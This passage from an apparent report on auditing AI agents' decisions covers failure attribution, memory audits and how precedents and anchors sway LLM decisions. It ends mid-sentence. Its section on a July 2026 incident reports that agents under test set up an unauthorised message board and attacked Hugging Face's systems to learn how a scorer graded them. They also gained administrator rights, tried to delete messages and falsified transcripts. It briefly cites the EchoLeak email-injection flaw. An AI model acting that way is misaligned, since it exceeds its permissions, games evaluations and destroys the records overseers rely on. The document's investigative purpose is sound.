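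Rombaut and colleagues compared Watson's reconstructions with reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote itself. They ran 374 questions with the model's reasoning mode on, then again with it off, and used Watson to reconstruct the reasoning for the second run. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions, and a judging model found the reasoning equivalent in 212 of these and different in the other 95. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that Watson may be closer to the truth where the reasoning differs, since a model's own account can be unfaithful. The comparison cannot show whether they are right, and the two texts also come from different runs.

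The practical benefit was small. The coding agent AutoCodeRover located the faulty code in 75 of 103 tasks when it received hints based on Watson's output, and in 71 when the hints were based on its answer alone. Another agent, OpenHands, located it in 34 and 33 of 57 tasks, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. A company that uses such reconstructions should label them as hypotheses and store them apart from anything the deciding agent wrote.

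### Separating the agent's account from an audit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, apply a similar separation to stored rules. MemoSync manages the memory of coding agents. Before each turn, the programmer confirms which stored items the agent will receive. While the agent works, it cites an item's number whenever it acts on that item, and these citations are its own account of what it used. After the turn, a separate branch of the conversation compares the full exchange with every item supplied and gives each one of four verdicts:

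| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Violated | The agent did not follow the item |
| Shaped | The item changed what the agent did |
| Not applicable | Nothing in the turn required the item |
| No visible effect | The audit found no sign of the item in the work |

The programmer also sees whether a verdict is based on the agent's citations or on the audit. In one example, a stored rule requires prices in whole cents, but the agent charges an order of 12.50 dollars as 12.5 instead of 1250. The audit marks the rule as violated and shows where in the output the violation occurs. It can do this even if the agent never cited the rule.

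Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 132 programmers, who each worked on two web applications over four sessions. A third of them used MemoSync, a third used an agent that managed its memory automatically, and the rest shared a text file of notes with the agent. After each session, the participants rated how far each stored item had been applied. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated this from the finished code, and its ratings matched those of two researchers for 97.5 percent of 200 sampled items.

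| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between believed and actual use, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Times a participant inspected the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The participants with MemoSync thus had a more accurate idea of what the agent had used. They inspected the memory far more often but did not report a higher workload. However, MemoSync also differed from the other two systems in how it selected, edited and transferred memories, so the study cannot show how much the audit contributed. Zhang and colleagues also did not report how often the audit's verdicts were correct.

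The audit is independent of the agent's citations, but it runs on the same underlying model and may share the agent's blind spots. A reader can confirm a violation from the output, because 12.5 is visibly not a whole number of cents. A verdict of "shaped" is harder to confirm because it is a claim about cause, and the audit doesn't rerun the task without the item to test it. If the reviewing agent at the warranty desk worked the same way, it could reliably report that a payment exceeded the 310-euro limit, but it would need to rerun the case without clause 9 to report that the clause was the reason for the payment.

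## Can an investigator trace an outcome back to its cause?

Rerunning a case without clause 9 tests only one reason behind one agent's proposal. When several agents handle a claim and it ends badly, an investigator first has to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and they assume the investigator has a complete trace.

In August 2026, a customer of the appliance company files a written claim for a tumble dryer. She bought it on 5 September 2024, so the 24-month warranty is still running, but the desk denies the claim as late. The trace has five steps:

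| Step | Agent | What it did | Would correcting this step have saved the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | Asked the sales system for the receipt and got an error message | No, because the agent got the receipt at step 2 anyway |
| 2 | Intake | Tried again and received a receipt dated 05/09/2024 | There was nothing to correct |
| 3 | Intake | Told the deciding agent that the customer bought the dryer on 9 May 2024 | Yes |
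| 4 | Deciding | Calculated that the warranty ended on 9 May 2026 and denied the claim | Yes, if the agent had opened the receipt and read the date correctly |
| 5 | Reviewing | Compared the denial with the message from step 3 and confirmed it | Yes, for the same reason |

The denial at step 4 traces back to step 3, which looks like an ordinary message. The deciding agent calculated correctly from the date it had. The only error message in the trace is at step 1, and that error did no harm.

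Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition of the decisive step:

$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 1,\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\}, \qquad (i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t$$

Here *τ* is the trace, and *Z* is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. The corrected trace, *τ* with the superscript (*i*, *t*), is what would have happened if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t* and the later steps had followed correctly from that. The set *C* contains every step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the decisive step is the earliest one. For the dryer, *C* contains steps 3, 4 and 5, so the decisive step is step 3, taken by the intake agent.

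An investigator who corrects step 5 and sees the claim succeed has therefore found a useful repair but not the earliest cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests diagnoses by rerunning failed cases, also distinguishes a useful repair from the earliest cause when describing its own score.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer questions that require tools such as a web browser. Software had generated all of the systems except Magentic-One, which people had designed by hand. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled these by discussion.

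The model GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps in three ways. These are its average results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| How the model read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake it saw | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half of the log with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
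| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Different methods were best at identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step. Reading everything at once helped the model compare the agents, but it then named the right step less often than random guessing would. In the longest runs (93 to 130 steps), all three methods missed nearly every decisive step.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer candidates. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also notes that an agent usually acts several times, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found an especially large gap on the Magentic-One runs, where GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 percent of runs and the right step in 6.9 percent.

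The difference matters for repairs. If the warranty desk blamed the intake agent because of the error message at step 1, it would identify the right agent for the wrong reason. It might then improve the connection to the sales system while the agent kept misreading dates.

There may be more than one step to find. In TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, annotators marked the errors in each trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that 81.1 percent of TRAIL's 143 traces contain more than one marked error, and that the average is about four. Anyone who labels a single step in such a trace has to choose among several.

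### The best results in 2026

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure from which a run never recovers. It labels 170 failed runs, including some from Who&When. In one Who&When run, the original label marked a failure that the system had recovered from by switching to another agent. The failure it never recovered from came later, when an agent made up a file path.

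Their system, AgentRx, turns tool descriptions, company policies and earlier results into constraints, then checks each step against them. In one run, a shop's agent told a customer that there were 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx counted the options in the tool's reply and found a different number. A model acting as judge receives a list of such violations with the evidence for each, and picks the critical step. On three of the four groups of runs, the results were:

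| Runs | Median length | Right agent | Right step | Right step with the same judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 of a single agent serving simulated shop customers | 36 steps | 66.7% | 42.7% | 29.9% |
| 44 of Magentic-One on web and file tasks | 33 steps | 71.2% | 36.4% | 32.6% |
| 42 of agents handling faults in a cloud service | 3 steps | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.2% |

On the fourth group, 45 runs from earlier collections, AgentRx found the right step in 61.5 percent of cases and the judge alone in 51.9 percent. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75 percent over an adapted version of the earlier Who&When method, but the gain over their own judge is much smaller. They also tried several versions of AgentRx and reported the most accurate one for each group, which somewhat inflates the figures. The most accurate version for the cloud service used a checklist of failure types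 but no list of violations.

A real violation can also mislead an investigator about where a run went wrong. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around that file. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run at step 51, long after the agent's mistake.

Other methods train a model for this task. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6 percent accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 63.9 percent for the step, on a mixture of coding, mathematics and agent tasks. *ReCast* (2026) ranks the steps of a run by how likely each is to be the cause. It ranked the right step first in 84.1 percent of cases on the AFTraj-2K benchmark, but in only 35.7 and 27.0 percent on two parts of the TraceElephant benchmark.

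*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a dataset of 380 full traces from three agent systems, 220 of them from failed runs. Another dataset, AFTraj, mixes natural failures with errors that researchers inserted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a classifier that reads one turn at a time did better than GPT-4.1 on AFTraj's inserted errors but worse on its natural failures. A high score on such a mixture may therefore be a poor predictor of how a method would do at a real warranty desk.

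A short list of candidate steps may be more useful to an investigator than a single answer. On the part of TraceElephant where ReCast's first choice was right in 35.7 percent of cases, its first five choices included the right step in 78.0 percent. The investigator can then check those five steps by hand or rerun the case, correcting one step each time.

### Scores that need no reading

Naagarajan and Streif show that some of these benchmarks reward guessing. They examined 596 failures by a Llama model that served simulated airline and shop customers. For each failure, they replayed the agent's changes to the database and looked for the first one that made the correct result impossible. Only 66 failures, or 11.1 percent, had such a step. In the others, the agent had left the task unfinished, often by handing it to a human, and could still have completed it.

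Benchmarks need a label even for these runs, so Naagarajan and Streif followed the convention of marking the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. On three sets of runs, a rule that always picks the last step was right in 67, 88 and 96 percent of cases. The rule did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed decisive step.

They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. On Magentic-One, the original Who&When paper's best method without access to the correct answers found 8.8 percent of the steps, fewer than the 12 percent found by always naming the last step. Later methods do beat the best rule. The best published results are 28 percent on Magentic-One and 52 percent on the generated systems, where always naming the first step would score 16 percent.

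The share of failures with a confirmed step also ranged from none of 30 for a Mistral model serving airline customers to 87.4 percent for GPT-4.1 serving a telephone company's customers. At the warranty desk, an unanswered claim may have no decisive step. In that case, an investigator would learn more by asking what should have prompted an agent to continue.

Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can look for the step that caused it. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares a model's internal activity with that of successful runs. If 5 percent of all runs fail and the detector is set to wrongly flag 10 percent of good runs, only a quarter of its alerts would be real failures. They suggest using it to decide which runs a person should review first.

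### Provenance that nobody recorded

All these methods start from a complete trace. In agents that keep a memory for months, the trace behind an old item may no longer exist. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of such systems, sorted 435 works by the stages of memory they deal with. A work could count towards several stages:

| Stage | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored items | 269 |
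| Writing new items | 200 |
| Auditing which items led to an action | 88 |
| Undoing the effects of a bad item | 27 |

The survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, so the imbalance matters more than the exact shares. It also found the work on auditing shallow. Its most concrete example is an interface that lets a user edit an agent's memory and see how the agent's behaviour changes. This shows how memory affects the agent's behaviour now, but not which item led to a particular past action.

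Ding and colleagues argue that better auditing tools alone cannot close this gap. If the software did not save an item's origin when an agent wrote it, a later auditor has only the item's current value and must guess where it came from. The same omission prevents repairs, because nobody can tell which other decisions relied on the item. If the intake agent's memory held only "dryer bought 9 May 2024", the desk could find the receipt again and correct the date, but it could not tell whether the agent had misread this receipt or copied the date from somewhere else.

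This seems right when the memory is the only record. When other records survive, an investigator can sometimes compare them to recover part of what is missing. A large investigation in the summer of 2026 depended on such comparisons.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what the agents did and why. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and METR published the results on 26 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that this was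 worth about $400,000.

The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The second was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chains of thought. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens.

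The selection of transcripts affected the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196 from agents that had used the message board. METR says it expanded and revised its report significantly after each return visit. To check what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Many transcripts lacked small parts, so the investigators had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

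The records were too long for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search them and pick out passages for people to check. These AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive action without making the deception clear.

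About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no case of its readers lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed. It still thinks it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them, and it is less confident in the result than in its findings on simpler incidents.

### What the records could settle

The investigators could answer some questions much better than others:

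| Question | What they could establish | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether a small part of the activity came from other models |
| What happened when? | The main board started on 8 July, the attack grew on 11 July, and activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July | Why so many runs ended at the same moment |
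| Why did the agents do it? | Mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would grade their tests, and less to steal the answers | How training had produced this behaviour, which was outside the agreed scope |
| Who organised the work? | One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that went back to it | How much the coordination helped the agents |

The evidence about motives comes largely from chains of thought, which may leave out some of what influenced an agent. In this case, the agents' messages and actions supported that evidence. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, joined anyway, and said they wanted to help the others.

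The definition of a decisive step does not fit this incident well. The first message on the main board is an obvious candidate, but the agents had already started another board about five hours earlier. Even if the main board's founder had kept to its task, other agents would probably have found each other. The investigation points to conditions that affected many agents at once. Some tests were impossible to pass as set, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, and the agents shared a system through which they could notice one another.

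The investigators could not test such explanations by rerunning the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered, assembled the data and could remove non-public information from the text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledges that it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its findings. OpenAI published its own report, drawing partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

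### Records that the agent cannot change

Agents had falsified some content in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would have preserved the false content along with the rest.

The message board had a similar weakness, because agents may have altered it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it by 19 July, according to OpenAI. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It thinks major changes were unlikely but could not rule them out.

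A log therefore needs at least one source that the recorded agent cannot write to. The software that carries out an action should report it directly to a separate system where the agent has no password or administrator rights. Each message should also be copied there as soon as an agent sends it.

The warranty desk already has some sources of this kind. The telephone system records that a call took place, and the bank records the payment. If the bank's figure differs from the one in the deciding agent's transcript, the desk has good reason to trust the bank's. But the bank's record doesn't show why the agent chose the amount, so these sources are better for checking what an agent did than why it did it.

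Investigators should apply the same caution to the AI that reads the logs. Having a model from another developer check a sample would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but people would still need to read the most important passages.

### What developers should keep

Correctly identifying the decisive step does not explain why the mistake happened. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and look for three kinds of causes. In the dryer case, the intake agent misread a date, which they would call a cognitive error, without implying that the agent thinks like a person. The ambiguous date on the receipt was a contextual factor. If nobody had told the agent which date format the shops use, that was a system factor. The company can change the receipts or the instructions more easily than it can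 stop a model from ever misreading a date.

Ezell and colleagues list the information that developers should keep so that investigators can test such explanations. METR had much of it:

| What Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Complete inputs and outputs, including reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, most of them missing a small part |
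| The time of each event and identifiers for the agents | Approximate start and end times; the investigators worked out the times of single actions and checked their method against 20 exact ones |
| Documentation of the system and a log of changes to it | Conversations with nine researchers; the published report omits some detail about the main model's training and use |
| Access to the same version of the model, to reconstruct the incident | None for the main model; free use of GPT-5.6 Sol |
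| What each agent did with its tools and what state the tools were in | Tool calls in the transcripts and a later copy of the message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |

This is far more than outsiders usually get. Ezell and colleagues contrast such access with public incident databases, which rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers obtain confidential data through an email. The public reports describe what the flaw allowed, but without the logs, the reasoning and the record of changes, outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or recognised them as the attacker's and followed them anyway.

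Complete logs are expensive to store and full of private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a fixed period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default as a similar practice. This works when people notice an incident quickly. OpenAI, for example, was already collecting evidence on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. But at the warranty desk, the accountant asks in May about a decision from 16 March, and under a 30-day rule the log would have been deleted in mid-April.

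## Do past decisions make new ones more consistent?

If the warranty desk keeps decision 412 until June, the deciding agent can read it before it answers the dishwasher claim. Whether this makes the desk more consistent depends on what consistency means:

| Meaning | How the desk could test it |
|---|---|
| Repeatability: the same case gets the same answer twice | Run the dishwasher claim ten times and count how often the agent pays |
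| Equal treatment: like cases get like answers | Compare claims that differ only in something irrelevant, such as how politely the customer writes |
| Compliance: decisions follow the written rule | Compare each decision with what the policy requires |

Past decisions can make a claims desk more consistent but less compliant with its policy. Suppose ten customers each send a written claim 26 months after buying a machine. None of them phoned earlier and no supervisor has allowed an exception, so version 3 of the policy requires the agent to deny all ten claims. Without past decisions, the agent denies seven and pays three. The shared decision records then supply one of those three payments as a precedent, and the agent pays the next ten claims of the same kind. These ten customers are treated equally, but all ten payments violate the policy.

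### Consistency without precedents

Current models usually repeat themselves. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each of its clinical cases to 12 models ten times and measured the spread of the answers by their entropy:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the share of runs that gave one of the two possible answers. The entropy is 0 if all ten runs agree, 0.47 if nine agree and 1 if they split evenly. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models. Among physicians it was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. The models' answers were almost as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians as on the others, so a consistent answer does not mean the case is clear.

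In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 percent of them. Older models were less consistent on hard questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named opposite winners when asked the same question again about court cases that had split the judges. This happened even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

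Decisions can also be repeatable without being right. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes repeatability from bias, and a biased judge can be perfectly repeatable. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 30 questions about contracts 12 times each. It answered 17 of them correctly every time and repeated the same wrong answer on two.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether complaints about US financial companies got the same decision when they stated the same facts. Two models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, imitating writers of different ages, regions, education and income, with instructions to keep every fact. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about paying money in 2.6 to 6.3 percent of comparisons, depending on the system that decided. Payment rates differed between groups by at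 most 0.5 percentage points, so an audit that compared only group averages would have missed most of the inconsistency. Some rewrites altered a fact, but decisions still differed among those in which two checking models found no material change.

As a remedy, the intake agent could rewrite every claim in the same plain style. When Priest tried this with GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting removed most of the gaps linked to education and income but did not make individual decisions more stable.

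### Precedents compared with written rules

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023; published at a conference in 2025) compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written guidelines. For the precedent method, software retrieved the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model marked which of them applied, and the decisions in those cases determined the answer. For the other method, the person or model decided from the guidelines. The tasks were to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5 as two groups of people would. An answer counted as accurate if it matched what the community or group had decided.

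| Community or group | Gain from precedents, human deciders | Gain from precedents, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |
| Toxicity: people who had seen such posts but not been targets | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity: people who had been targets | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |

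The gains are large in four of the five groups. The exception is a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents had less to clarify there because the moderators tolerate ambiguous comments.

The gains depended on the precedents being binding. The human participants also made free decisions after looking at the same past cases. In the four groups with significant gains, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines, while in AmItheAsshole they were 20 points more accurate. Chen and Zhang did not test free decisions with the language model. The agent at the warranty desk reads precedents and then decides for itself, so it may not get the benefit of binding precedents.

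Their study also treated past decisions as correct. This makes sense on Reddit, where the software is meant to match a community's practice. At the warranty desk, the standard is the written policy, which a past payment may have violated.

### Switching only the recorded decisions

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied cases in which written rules should decide and precedents should only help. One of them paraphrased nine public policies, including the refund rules of the game shop Steam, Apple's limited warranty and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties, and wrote 310 requests under them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without precedents. The 65 requests that it approved one, two or three times counted as borderline.

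Each of the 65 requests then got six near-copies, each with one to five details changed. Under the policy, three of these should be approved and three denied. DeepSeek decided each original request again, with a search tool returning one set of three as precedents. The precedents' recorded decisions were all APPROVE, all DENY or left out. The request and the policy stayed the same throughout, and the model was instructed to apply the policy to the facts.

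In one request, a customer asks Steam for a refund on a game that she bought nine days ago and played for three hours. An update has since removed the online mode that the shop advertised. Steam guarantees refunds only within 14 days and under two hours of play, and reviews other requests individually. The three precedents were near-copies of her request that deserved denial, such as one for the same game bought 200 days ago and played for 120 hours. The model approved her request in none of six tries when the precedents were marked DENY, and in all six when they were marked APPROVE. In one explanation for an approval, it referred to "similar past cases".

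These are the approval rates for all 65 requests, with six tries per request and condition:

| Recorded decision on the three precedents | Facts of the precedents support approval | Facts of the precedents support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without precedents, the model approved 55.1 percent. The effect *L* of the recorded decisions is the difference between the top and bottom rows, averaged over the two columns. The effect *F* of the facts is the difference between the columns in the middle row:

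$$L = \frac{(44.1 - 5.6) + (73.6 - 28.7)}{2} = 41.7, \qquad F = 33.1 - 59.2 \approx -26.2$$

(The last digit of *F* comes from the unrounded rates.) Changing DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 41.7 points (95 percent interval 31.3 to 52.0). Precedents whose facts supported approval lowered it by 26.2 points compared with precedents whose facts supported denial (interval 12.8 to 40.0).

GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern under the nine policies, with effects of 32.7 and −21.0 points. On six policies of invented organizations, switching the recorded decisions raised approval by 53.7 points in DeepSeek, 31.2 in Luna and 30.9 in Claude Haiku 5.5. In a separate comparison, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Part of that reduction may have occurred because DeepSeek approved far fewer requests when it reasoned, even without precedents.

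The table also shows that using only correct records would still change how many borderline claims a desk paid. The approval rate fell from 55.1 percent without precedents to 44.1 percent with correctly approved precedents and 28.7 percent with correctly denied ones.

### Why favourable facts lowered approval

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. One is discriminative inference, in which the model uses the precedents to work out what the request lacks. The near-copies that deserved approval differed from the Steam request only in playing time, which ranged from 40 minutes to an hour and a half, so the request's three hours stood out. The other is a contrast bias, in which strong precedents make any request look weaker, much as an average essay may get a lower mark after several excellent ones.

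Discriminative inference can be sensible. If the store supplies three late claims that the warranty desk paid, and each has a phone note with a serial number, the agent has some reason to notice that the dishwasher's note has none. But if the facts only corrected mistakes, they should lower approval mainly for requests that deserve denial. Three people therefore judged 40 of the requests from the written policy, without seeing any recorded decisions. On the 19 requests that they approved, the effect of the facts was −24.6 points, and on the 20 that they denied it was −23.3. (They found that the last one had too little information.)

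Precedents with favourable facts therefore moved the model away from the human answer on requests that deserved approval. With so few requests, the difference between the two groups could be as large as 25 points in either direction. The result also fits both explanations, because a model that looks for what a request lacks may give weight to a detail that isn't decisive under the rules.

Precedents that deserve approval under entirely different rules would distinguish between the two explanations. A contrast bias would still make them lower approval, while discriminative inference would give them no effect because they don't reveal anything the request lacks. The experiment had too few such precedents to tell which explanation is right.

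### How far the result extends

The effect of the recorded decisions depended heavily on how similar the precedents were to the new request. In another run, DeepSeek decided the 65 requests with precedents written for a different request under the same policy. Switching those recorded decisions raised approval by 9.0 points (interval 0.0 to 16.5), compared with 42.7 points in the same run when the precedents were near-copies of the request. The effect of the facts remained large, at −22.3 points. A washing-machine claim is not a near-copy of a dishwasher claim, so decision 412 might influence the June decision less than the main result suggests, though a desk that handles thousands of late claims a year would have closer matches.

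The effect was small outside the borderline group. On 72 other requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, switching the recorded decisions raised approval by 4.0 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the precedents shown with these requests were written for other requests, and such precedents had little effect on borderline requests either. Closely matching precedents may still sway an agent on requests it otherwise decides consistently. Without precedents, Luna gave the same answer in all six tries to 45 of the 65 requests, but switching the decisions on near-copies raised its approval of those 45 by 27.2 points.

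Correct precedents may also help. Yao and colleagues wrote 24 cases whose answers software can compute, for example by counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek got 79.9 percent right without precedents, 93.8 percent with correctly decided precedents and 81.2 percent when the decisions in those precedents were reversed. The difference between the scores with correct and reversed decisions could be due to chance.

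All the main requests and their near-copies came from one person, although the three human judges agreed with the intended decision on all 20 near-copies they checked. The experiment did not use precedents from a company's real stream of claims.

A correct past decision can lead an agent to break a rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in 13 models with openly available weights. For example, after an agent had correctly deleted a file that was no longer under a legal hold, it was more likely to delete a similar file that was still under one. Writing each item's current status next to it removed most of the effect. The warranty desk could similarly put "exception, approved by supervisor for this claim only" beside the decision in entry 412.

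### Rechecking stored decisions

Since a wrong record can influence new decisions, the desk might want another model to check records before the deciding agent sees them. Yao and colleagues tested this on 468 stored cases under invented policies, after reversing up to half of the recorded decisions. For each of 34 borderline requests, a keyword search retrieved three cases. A checking model decided these cases again from their facts alone, and its answers replaced the stored decisions.

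DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5 were each tested as the checker in two versions. In the full version, the checker judged each of the three retrieved cases separately. In the cheaper version, it first judged all three together, then rechecked individually only those it was unsure about or that matched the search especially well.

The goal, set in advance, was to remove at least 70 percent of the influence of wrong records when a quarter of the stored records were wrong at random. Without a check, the precedents moved decisions a net 15.7 points in the wrong direction. The four versions of the method reduced this shift by an estimated 31 to 50 percent, which fell short of the goal, and chance could explain each reduction.

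The planned score also counted the checkers' own mistakes, which would have occurred even in a store with no errors. An additional analysis, not planned in advance, measured only how far decisions moved in the direction of the reversed records:

| What the deciding model saw | Shift, a random quarter of the store wrong | Shift, a quarter wrong among the top search results | Accuracy on 44 clear cases |
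|---|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 points | 40.2 points | 94.7% |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work each one out again | 10.8 points | 39.2 points | 97.0% |
| Decisions fully rechecked by DeepSeek | −2.0 points | 4.9 points | 97.0% |
| Decisions fully rechecked by Haiku | 3.9 points | 9.8 points | 96.2% |
| Facts only | 2.9 points | 16.7 points | 96.2% |
| No precedents | 7.8 points | 18.6 points | 89.4% |

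The accuracy figures are for the store with random errors. The last row isn't zero because a model without precedents also loses the influence of the correct records. On this measure, rechecking removed most of the harm, even when the errors were concentrated in the cases that the search was most likely to find. Asking the deciding model to work out each past decision again hardly helped with those concentrated errors. When the errors were random, showing only the facts of past cases, without the decisions, did about as well as rechecking and takes no extra work. But the facts alone also influence decisions.

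Rechecking may have a downside when the records are already correct. With an error-free store, repeating the same request with the same precedents changed 14.7 percent of the decisions. With a checker, 21.6 to 30.4 percent differed from those made with the stored decisions, although this increase was clearly more than chance for only one of the four versions. DeepSeek also had an advantage as a checker because it had helped decide which cases went into the store.

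Decision 412 would be hard to recheck. A model given only the dates and the phone note might well change "paid" to "denied", because neither shows that the supervisor had allowed an exception. The desk should therefore tell the checker who approved each decision, and send doubts about a human decision back to a human.

### When a reviewer sees the first answer

The reviewing agent sees an earlier judgment of the same claim, not just of a similar one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models were also told that the text was a revision and had an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight gave lower scores in this condition, with average drops ranging from 0.03 points for one Llama model to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All eight models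 date from 2025 or earlier.

GPT-4.1 was then tested on 441 messages that people had sorted by whether they complied with a messaging company's rules. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors on its own, but only 11.3 percent when it also saw the old label and the revision details. When shown the old label, it switched to a wrong answer on 10.2 percent of the messages it had sorted correctly without one. A warning to ignore the earlier information prevented the loss of accuracy in this task, but did not reduce that information's effect on scores in a separate test. Asking for step-by-step analysis did not reliably fix the problem either.

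Earlier decisions about other cases can also influence an agent that works through many cases in one conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) showed 12 models between 5 and 50 earlier yes-or-no judgments before asking them to judge an item in code review, content moderation or meal assessment. The model's most common answer over ten tries changed in 15.3 percent of the combinations of model, item and history. With so few tries, some of these changes were probably due to chance. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model had wavered without a history. It was no larger after 50 earlier judgments than after five.

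Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item when a mistake would be serious. At the warranty desk, the reviewing agent should also reach its own decision before it sees the deciding agent's. A reviewer that starts from the first answer may confirm mistakes it would otherwise have caught.

### What to measure before showing precedents

Before it connects the store to the deciding agent, the desk should collect claims that the agent sometimes pays and sometimes denies, and add some that it always decides the same way. It can then run every claim several times under each of these conditions:

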